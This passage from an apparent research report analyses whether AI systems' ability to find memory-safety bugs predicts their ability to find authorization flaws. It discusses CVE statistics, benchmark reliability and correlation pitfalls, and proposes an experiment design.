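AI may not have caused most of the growth. From January to October 2026, 2,290 records credited an AI system with the discovery, compared with 268 in all of 2025, but such records made up only 2.4% to 2.8% of the total in each quarter. Even if all 2,290 flaws would have gone unfound without AI, they would account for less than 5% of the increase. AI's true contribution is probably larger, because most records don't list the tool that found the flaw. Only 43% of the 2026 records list any finder, and about 6% of those list an AI system.

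Changes in who issues records could also matter. Six issuers (GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft) accounted for two-thirds of the increase. The number of people and organizations named as finders rose from 3,987 to 10,326, and first-time finders received 70% of the credits in 2026. Cheap AI tools could have attracted many of these newcomers, but the records don't show how much of the increase came from better tools and how much from more people looking.

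Even if AI did cause most of the growth, different systems could be finding different classes of flaw. The totals could hide this, as could the pooled results of the AI Cyber Challenge. People could also be supplying what the models lack, for example by setting up accounts and explaining an application's rules. In either case, the public records would look much the same as if a single system could find every kind of flaw unaided.

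Every class can grow, but at very different rates. If, for example, memory bugs rose from 10,000 to 40,000 and authorization flaws from 5,000 to 5,500, memory bugs would have quadrupled while authorization flaws would have risen by only a tenth. Lbath and colleagues chart the monthly records by class but don't give totals for each, so their published figures don't allow a precise comparison of growth rates.

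Lbath and colleagues also compare records by who published them. Records that vendors and software projects issued for their own products rose 2.8-fold, while those from third parties, such as researchers and bug-bounty programmes, rose only 1.6-fold. They take this as a sign that the owners of code have gained the most from AI so far. An owner has the source code, can create test accounts and knows what each user should be able to do. These advantages matter most for authorization and logic flaws, so differences in access may explain part of the apparent difference between bug classes. However, the third-party group also includes the issuers that cover WordPress plugins, which have mainly web flaws, so the two groups differ in software type as well.

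The roughly 2,600 CVE records that name an AI finder could provide a better comparison, because CVE records can include the type of weakness. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of these records rated high or critical was about the same as for other records from the same issuers. A similar comparison by bug class would show whether AI systems find proportionally fewer authorization flaws than other finders do in the same companies' software. It would not show how often the systems had looked for each class and found nothing.

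## How to test whether one bug class predicts another

Testing many AI systems on the same known flaws and counting the misses would measure transfer better than public records do. The test would also have to separate skill at a bug class from everything else that affects the score.

### What goes into a score

The earlier formula from educational testing is simpler in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the success rate. Log-odds are 0 at a success rate of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. A system's score on one bug class is then roughly

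log-odds = general ability + class skill + help from scaffold and oracle − difficulty + noise.

General ability helps with every class, such as reading code well. Class skill is extra ability on one class, such as knowing the many ways login tokens go wrong. Noise is chance variation from the run and from the choice of tasks.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses a simpler version, with one number for each agent and one for each task. The paper cautions that the agent's number may also reflect the quality of its scaffold and tools, and that the task's number may also reflect how familiar the task is and how strict the grading is. To separate these influences, a researcher has to change one at a time.

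| Term | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| General ability | Different models with one scaffold, averaged over many bug classes |
| Class skill | Two models on the same tasks: how much the gap between them changes from one class to another |
| Scaffold | One model on the same tasks with two scaffolds |
| Oracle | One model and scaffold on the same tasks, with and without the oracle |
| Difficulty | An outside measure, such as the time human experts need to find each flaw |
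| Noise | The same system on the same tasks again, and on a fresh set of similar tasks |

Testing both bug classes with an oracle, or both without one, could greatly change the measured gap between them. Suppose a model finds 60% of memory bugs with AddressSanitizer and 35% without it. It finds 40% of authorization flaws when testers plant secret markers as an oracle and 20% when they don't. Most published comparisons would use the 60% and the 20%, a gap of 1.79 in log-odds. The gap is 0.81 with an oracle for both classes and 0.77 with no oracle for either, so more than half of the original gap came from the oracle.

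The AI Cyber Challenge held difficulty constant, but its scores reflect both the model and the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues report that two of the seven teams used only fuzzing to produce their proofs of vulnerability.

Results also vary from run to run, which a single score doesn't show. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) had ten inexpensive models look for 95 published flaws, with four passes over each. In 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw, it missed the same flaw on at least one other pass. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, two of the same researchers, Buran and Čadek, report that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent coin flips would.

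### Why a correlation can mislead

The prediction claim is about a correlation across systems. If all the systems use one scaffold and the same tasks, the model above implies that the correlation between two bug classes is

*G* / (*G* + *C* + *N*),

where *G*, *C* and *N* are the variances (a measure of spread) of general ability, class skill and noise. This assumes that *C* and *N* are the same for both classes and that the two class skills are unrelated. The correlation therefore depends on which systems a researcher tests and on how many tasks each test contains, as well as on the bug classes.

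#### Pooling old and new models

Suppose that among models of one generation *G* and *C* are both 1 and there is no noise, so the correlation is 0.5. Adding an equal number of newer models whose general ability is 4 units higher raises *G* to 5 and the correlation to 0.83. The correlation rises because the newer models beat the older ones on both classes, even though the link between the classes is no closer than before.

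The research organization Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of general AI benchmarks. It warns that correlations tend to be stronger when the benchmarks cover models with a wide range of release dates. One of its data sets runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

One remedy is to predict each score from the model's release date and then correlate the residuals. Zhu (2026) did this for twelve general benchmarks in *One Capability or Many?*. Before the adjustment, a single factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. The adjustment lowered the factor's share by 14.9 percentage points.

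Zhu points out that the part of the correlation linked to release date includes real progress, so removing it isn't always right. Someone asking whether next year's models will be better at authorization flaws can reasonably use the pooled trend, but a company choosing between two current systems needs the correlation within one generation.

#### Testing only the best systems

Leading systems have similar general ability, so *G* is smaller among them. If *G* falls from 1 to 0.25 in the example, the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Choosing only top systems can lower it further, because a system that is weak on memory bugs reaches the top group only if it is strong on something else.

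*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. It tested eleven agents on finding and repairing flaws planted in real open-source projects. The agents received a description of each system and its likely attackers, but not the type, location or number of the flaws. The benchmark has 100 public tasks and 150 private ones of much the same kind. Across all eleven agents, the published scores on the two sets correlate at about 0.93 (0.82 using ranks). Among the four leading agents, the correlation is about −0.18, and Gemini 4 Argon, first on the public tasks, comes last of the four on the private ones.

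The four agents' overall scores are within three percentage points of each other, so small chance differences determine their ranking. Their ranking therefore doesn't show that skill on the public tasks fails to transfer to the private ones. For the same reason, a study of only the best three or four systems could easily find no correlation between performance on memory bugs and on authorization flaws, even if skill does transfer.

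#### Using too few tasks

A test's reliability is the correlation one would expect between its scores and those on an equivalent test with different tasks. Low reliability weakens any correlation with another test:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation is only 0.8 × √0.30, or about 0.44.

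These are realistic values. The public part of CWE-bench has 15 tasks on memory and resource safety and 10 on access control. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliability changes with the number of tasks. Applied to the correlation of 0.93 between the two large sets, it gives reliabilities of about 0.63 for 15 tasks and 0.53 for 10. A true correlation of 0.8 would then appear as about 0.46. With only eleven agents, the 95% confidence interval around 0.46 would run from about −0.2 to 0.8. (The estimate treats tasks from different classes as interchangeable, so it is only a rough guide.)

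A researcher can estimate the true correlation between scores on two bug classes by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. But this also magnifies the error from having few systems, and the estimate can exceed 1. Testing each system on more tasks is a better solution.

### What failures can tell

Suppose a system attempts 20 authorization targets and finds nothing. If its true success rate were 14%, it would still fail on all 20 about 5% of the time, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. The result therefore rules out only success rates above about 14% at 95% confidence. At a 14% rate, a company that scanned code containing 1,000 similar flaws would find about 140 of them. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 attempts with no successes, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

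When a system fails on all 20 targets, the usual formula for error bars gives a margin of zero, as if success were impossible. Bowyer et al. (2025) show in *Position* that such formulas usually underestimate uncertainty dramatically on small AI tests, and they recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Repeating each task doesn't solve the problem, because a system that fails on a target once will often fail on it again. Four attempts at each of 20 targets therefore provide less information than one attempt at each of 80.

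A test of transfer should record why each attempt failed. The system may have refused the request, run out of time, never reached the relevant code, read the code but missed the flaw, or found the flaw and then discarded it. CWE-bench counts a safety-filter refusal as a failure, which is sensible for someone choosing a product. But if filters block requests about memory corruption more often than requests about invoice permissions, the difference in scores will not accurately measure the difference in skill.

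### What existing studies of scores have found

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Item response theory, the source of the earlier formula, estimates each system's ability and each task's difficulty from individual successes and failures. Researchers have applied both to AI systems, but no published study appears to report a correlation between memory-safety and authorization scores.

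Studies of general benchmarks usually find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, almost the same share as in Zhu's analysis. But the number of factors depends partly on the method. Zhu cites earlier studies that found three factors in one set of models and eight in another.

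Zhu also asked whether the four of his twelve benchmarks that imitate paid work measure something distinct. They did not form a factor of their own. But when he hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the others, the linear methods that predicted best did slightly better with several factors than with one, while other methods did better with one. Bug classes could behave the same way, so separate memory and authorization scores might still be useful even if one general factor dominates.

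A model's results may vary more across security tests than across general ones. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports that a model's knowledge of security does not imply an ability to attack or defend systems. However, this finding compares kinds of task rather than bug classes.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. They include CyberGym, whose flaws are mostly memory bugs, and two web tests, CVE-Bench and XBOW's. On this index, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. But combining the scores assumes a common ability, so the index can't be used to test whether one exists. Epoch AI also considers CyberGym essentially saturated. The best models score close to the achievable maximum, so their scores differ little, which weakens any correlation with other benchmarks. Most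 of the benchmarks also measure how well models exploit flaws rather than find them.

*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* studies a task closer to finding flaws. It fitted a statistical model with three dimensions of ability to 25,000 attempts, in which 50 language models each examined 50 published flaws ten times. The three dimensions suggest that detection may involve more than one skill, but they need not correspond to bug classes. The researchers chose flaws that models find on some runs and miss on others, which suits a study of reliability but leaves out flaws that are consistently easy or hard.

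#### Two tests that report results by class

HoF-Bench and CWE-bench both report results for separate bug classes. In HoF-Bench, all ten models used the same scaffold, and Simecek and colleagues could count misses because they knew which flaws the code contained. Of the 95 flaws, 37 are authentication and authorization flaws in three programming languages. On average, 8.1 of the ten models found each of these flaws in JavaScript, 5.8 in PHP and 3.0 in C. Across all 95 flaws, language explained more than twice as much of the variation in difficulty as bug class did.

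This result is a strong reason not to attribute the whole gap between memory bugs in C and authorization flaws in web applications to bug class. The models did worst in the language where memory bugs occur, which is the reverse of the expected pattern. Larger files were also harder, with a correlation of −0.47 between code size and detection.

HoF-Bench has important limits. The models received the files containing each flaw, so they did not have to search a whole project, nor did they have to trigger the flaw. A language model judged the reports, and no human audited its verdicts. All 95 flaws came from AISLE, the company that employs the researchers, so flaws that AISLE's own system can't find are missing. The flaws also come from just eight projects, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a language from the effect of the particular programs written in it. Simecek and colleagues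 estimated only one ability per model because four passes were too few to estimate several abilities separately.

In CWE-bench, the agents averaged 46.5% on authentication and sessions, the second-hardest of ten classes. The best agent scored 59.8% there and 79.5% on cryptography and secrets. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each led three classes, Gemini 4 Argon led two, Muse Wonder led one, and the remaining class was a tie.

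Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that a benchmark with only a few classes can rank agents differently from a broad one. That is plausible, but it is weak evidence for separate skills that different agents lead in different classes. Each class has only 17 to 40 tasks, and a score of 65% on 25 tasks has a standard error of up to about 10 percentage points. Even if all four agents were equally skilled, different ones would lead in different classes by chance.

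CWE-bench's classes are also broader than the ones in this report. It puts path traversal under access control, and its logic-flaw class includes unhandled errors. An agent must repair a flaw as well as find it, so a low score may reflect a bad patch.

| Study | Systems | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 421 model configurations, 96 with every score | 12 general benchmarks | One dominant factor, partly a trend over time |
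| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 general benchmarks | One factor with 75% of the variance |
| Epoch AI | Leading models since 2024 | About 15 security benchmarks | One index, with a common ability assumed |
| *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* | 50 models | 50 published flaws | A model with three dimensions |
| Simecek and colleagues | 10 models, one scaffold | 95 published flaws | Language matters more than bug class |
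| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | 11 agents, four scaffolds | 250 planted flaws | The leader changes between classes |

### The missing experiment

A direct test of transfer would need about 30 models, ranging from cheap to leading ones and released within roughly six months of each other. The short release window would limit the effect of model generations, and the range would avoid testing only near-identical systems. Every model would use the same scaffold, number of attempts and token limit. The UK's AI Security Institute already does this when it compares models with human experts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute based one of its estimates on a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Since some models may suit a particular scaffold better, researchers should repeat part of the test with a second one.

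#### Choosing the targets

Testing 60 flaws in each of the five bug classes would require 300 flaws. By the same estimate as before, a 60-task test would have a reliability of about 0.87, so a true correlation of 0.8 between two classes would appear as 0.70. With 30 models, the 95% interval around 0.70 would be about 0.45 to 0.85. If a model succeeded on none of the 60 flaws in a class, its true success rate there would likely be below 5%.

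The test should include flaws from each bug class in each type of software where possible. Some combinations don't exist. For example, ordinary JavaScript code has no buffer overflows, and a parsing library has no users to authorize.

| Software type | Memory-safety | Injection | Authentication | Authorization | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C library | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| C server with user accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
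| Web application with source code | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same application without source code | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The C server is the most valuable row because all five classes can occur in the same kind of program. Such targets exist. For example, Claude found both buffer overflows and a login bypass in FreeRDP, which is remote-desktop software. The last two rows would contain identical flaws, so any difference in their results would come from access to the code. The scaffold should supply working accounts for every target that needs them, or the test will partly measure skill at logging in.

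Within each row, the researchers should match the classes for code size and the time human experts need to find the flaw. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organization METR, similarly uses human completion time as a proxy for difficulty. The proxy has a weakness for vulnerabilities, because a specialist in memory bugs may take days to find an authorization flaw that a web tester would see in an hour. The times for each class should therefore come from specialists in that class. Flaws that none of them finds should stay in the test, with a note of how long they tried.

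The flaws must be newer than the models' training data. Planting them in real code makes this easy and gives a complete list of the flaws to find, but planted flaws may look unnatural. Lbath and colleagues count results on planted flaws only as benchmark evidence, even when the surrounding software is real. A smaller set of recently discovered, unpublished flaws would show whether results on the planted ones are misleading. Each target should also have a repaired copy, so that a system can't score well by reporting every function as vulnerable. HoF-Bench had no repaired copies and could not measure false alarms.

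#### Supplying and withholding the oracle

Every model would attempt every flaw under two conditions. In one, it could submit an attack and be told whether it worked. The researchers would check attacks on memory bugs with AddressSanitizer, and attacks on authorization flaws with secret markers or against a written rule. In the other condition, the model would have to choose which findings to report without this feedback. The researchers would grade both conditions with the same hidden tests.

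The oracle should answer only yes or no, and only a limited number of times. An explanation such as "customers may not read each other's invoices" would supply the hypothesis as well as check it. Even a yes or no reveals a little about the rule, which is a reason to run both conditions.

With four attempts at each flaw, the design requires 72,000 runs, not counting the condition without source code. CWE-bench's agents cost $1.78 per attempt on average, so the runs might cost around $130,000. Paying specialists to search 300 programs would probably cost more.

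#### Analysing the results

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimates each model's ability separately on each of eight safety benchmarks, then applies factor analysis to those abilities. The same method would suit vulnerabilities, with each bug class taking the place of a benchmark. The method assumes that no task depends on two of the abilities at once, so flaws that combine classes, such as an injection that first requires a login bypass, would need separate treatment.

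The researchers should also check whether scores on memory bugs improve predictions of authorization scores made from a general measure of capability. Epoch AI's general index gives an expected score on each benchmark for a model of a given overall ability. The researchers could calculate similar expected scores for each bug class and subtract them from each model's actual scores to find its unexpected strengths and weaknesses. If models that do unexpectedly well on memory bugs also do unexpectedly well on authorization flaws, the two bug classes share a skill specific to security. If not, memory scores may still predict authorization scores, but a general benchmark would predict them equally well.

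Testing the causal claim requires another experiment, using an open-weight model. The researchers would train one copy on memory bugs and another on the same amount of ordinary programming, then test both on all five classes. Without the second copy, they couldn't tell whether a gain on authorization bugs came from studying memory bugs or from reading more code. They would also have to repeat the training several times, since two copies can differ by chance.

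The table gives results that would support or count against each meaning of transfer. It uses a 40% success rate as the threshold for "high". This threshold is arbitrary, but the researchers must set it in advance. If a system finds 31 of 60 flaws, its true success rate is above 40% at 95% confidence.

| Meaning | Supporting result | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Systems that find at least 31 of the 60 memory bugs also find at least 31 of the 60 authorization flaws | Systems with high memory scores find few authorization flaws |
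| Prediction | Models of one generation rank in a similar order on both classes, and memory scores forecast the authorization scores of models left out of the analysis | The correlation is near zero after correction for reliability |
| Cause | The copy trained on memory bugs gains more on authorization than the copy trained on ordinary code | Both copies gain equally on authorization, or neither gains |

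The answers could differ between the two oracle conditions. If a system passed the level test only with an oracle, it would be able to find authorization flaws, but a company could rely on it only after building a way to check the results.

Some of this analysis can be done without new runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues have released the outcomes of all 4,400 attempts on their public tasks. Eight of the eleven agents used the same scaffold, OpenCode, so those eight models' scores on memory and access-control bugs could be compared, though the result would be very imprecise. Simecek and colleagues have released their 7,600 records, which would allow a similar comparison of ten models within the C projects alone.
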